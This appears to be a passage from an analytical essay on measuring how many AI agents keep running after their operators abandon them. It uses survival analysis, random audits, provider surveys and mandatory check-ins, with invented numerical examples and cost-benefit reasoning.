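Planted agents may also differ from real ones. *A review of raptor carcass persistence trials and the practical implications* (Wilson, Hulka and Bennun, 2022) reports that the carcasses biologists use as substitutes for birds of prey often disappear sooner than raptor carcasses. A new test agent might likewise stand out more than one that has been sending the same report for three years. Researchers would need the dates of at least some real cases to correct for this.

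### Agents nobody has found yet

When the trial ends, some planted agents will probably still be unnoticed. Leaving them out would make noticing look too fast, and so would pretending that somebody found them on the last day. The usual solution is a Kaplan-Meier curve, which *Estimand-based Inference in Presence of Long-Term Survivors* (2024) writes as a product over the days on which something happened:

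S(t) = product of (1 − d/y).

Here d is the number of agents found on a given day, and y is the number still unnoticed and under observation just before that day. An agent that drops out for an unrelated reason counts in y until it does, but never in d.

In an invented trial, researchers plant 20 agents and follow them for 180 days:

| Day | What happens | Under observation just before | Share still unnoticed |
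|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Staff find 8 | 20 | 12/20 = 60% |
| 30 | Staff find 3 | 12 | 60% × 9/12 = 45% |
| 45 | A test server fails and 3 agents stop | 9 | 45% |
| 90 | Staff find 2 | 6 | 45% × 4/6 = 30% |
| 180 | The trial ends with 4 not found | 4 | 30% |

The 13 agents that staff found had gone unnoticed for 27 days on average. Counting the other seven as found on their last day of observation raises the average to 60 days. The area under the curve gives 76 days, which includes only time unnoticed within the first 180 days. The full mean must be longer, because 30 percent of the agents are still unnoticed when the trial ends.

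We cannot conclude that 30 percent will never be noticed. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024) warns that people who judge by eye whether a curve has levelled off can overestimate the size of the group that never has the event. *Improved Non-parametric Penalized Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Arbitrarily Censored Survival Data* (2021) calls anything after the last observation "pure extrapolation". A planted trial can therefore correct the estimate for agents that last weeks or months, but not for the ten-year cases.

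### Random audits of running agents

A random audit is better for finding the long cases. A hosting company could draw agents at random from those running on its machines and ask each operator to show that someone is attending to the agent. In the invented population where 1 percent of cases last ten years, those cases would eventually make up 65 percent of the abandoned agents in such an audit. This length bias makes a snapshot a poor guide to new cases, but it helps an audit find long ones. *Backward estimation of stochastic processes with failure events as time origins* (2010) similarly notes that medical studies observe more of the longest durations by recruiting people who are already ill than by following new patients.

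The auditor can also correct for the bias by recording when each agent lost its operator. If agents are abandoned at a steady rate, the number found at each age is proportional to the share that last that long. For example, if a large audit finds 100 agents abandoned in the past week and 10 abandoned in the same week a year ago, roughly 10 percent last a year. If the rate of abandonment has doubled since then, the figure is about 20 percent.

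A small audit provides little evidence, however. If the true share of abandoned agents is r, the chance that an auditor checks 60 agents and finds none abandoned is (1 − r)⁶⁰, which falls to 5 percent when r is 4.9 percent. The rule of three gives almost the same answer, 3/60 = 5 percent. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* traces the rule to a 1983 paper called "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?"

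In a population of one million agents, 5 percent is 50,000, nearly three times the central estimate. If the central estimate were exactly right, an audit of 60 agents would find no abandoned ones about 35 percent of the time. To bring the upper limit down to 0.1 percent, or 1,000 agents, the auditor would have to check about 3,000 agents and find none abandoned.

### Provider records and required check-ins

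Model providers could look for abandonment across many companies at once, including ones that have closed. A provider could write to the owners of accounts that send regular automatic requests to its models and count those who don't answer. Many of them will have ignored the message, so the provider would need to contact a sample in some other way. If 1,000 of 10,000 owners don't reply, and telephone calls to 100 of those show that eight agents have been abandoned, the estimate is 80 agents, or 0.8 percent of the accounts. This assumes that owners who do reply are attending to their agents, and it misses agents that run free models on their owners' machines.

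Required check-ins would measure the yearly share of agents that people abandon, the input with the least evidence. Operators would have to confirm every 90 days that they still wanted each agent, and any agent they didn't confirm would pause. The company could investigate whether the operator behind each missed check-in had left, lost interest or gone on holiday. Some people would confirm without looking, and some might have the agent confirm for them, so the count would be too low unless the company tested a few of the confirmations.

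Check-ins would also shorten the unnoticed runs they measure. An agent abandoned at a random time would run for at most 90 more days, and 45 on average if nothing else stopped it first. In the invented mixture, the mean time running unnoticed would fall from 127 days to about 19, and the stock from 17,400 to about 2,600. Even the ten-year cases would end within 90 days unless someone confirmed them by mistake.

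### Which decisions can use a rough estimate

The estimate is good enough for a decision when the best choice is the same across most of the range of plausible values.

A hypothetical company with 10,000 agents would have about 174 abandoned ones at the central rate of 1.74 percent, with a range from about 10 to 3,100. If each abandoned agent costs $5 a day, it wastes $1,825 a year. Setting expiry dates on keys when people create agents might cost $10,000 a year in total, and would pay for itself by preventing six abandoned agents from running all year. A policy that prevented nearly all of them would still be worthwhile if the estimate were about 30 times too high, and would save more if the estimate were too low.

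The case for quarterly check-ins is less clear-cut. If each takes two minutes at $50 an hour, they cost about $67,000 a year. Reducing the 174 agents by 85 percent would save about $270,000, so the check-ins would cost more than they save if the estimate were more than four times too high. The company should probably try them on a few hundred agents first, or require them only for agents that can spend money or contact strangers.

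Choosing the highest plausible figure to be safe can also lead to bad decisions. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that it is better to be "candid than conservative" and to use all the available information. Suppose the company treats the central estimate as equivalent to having found one abandoned agent in 58, then audits 60 more and finds none. Its new estimate is 1 in 118, or 0.85 percent, which means about 85 abandoned agents. Budgeting for the upper limit of 5 percent would mean preparing for 500, and the money might do more good elsewhere.

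Other decisions need much more accurate estimates. An insurer that set its premiums for 17,400 abandoned agents when there were 174,000 would collect about a tenth of what it had to pay out. A regulator couldn't use two such estimates to tell whether a new rule had halved the number of abandoned agents, because each could be wrong by a factor of 18. The regulator would need random audits before and after the rule, using the same method and large enough to detect the change.
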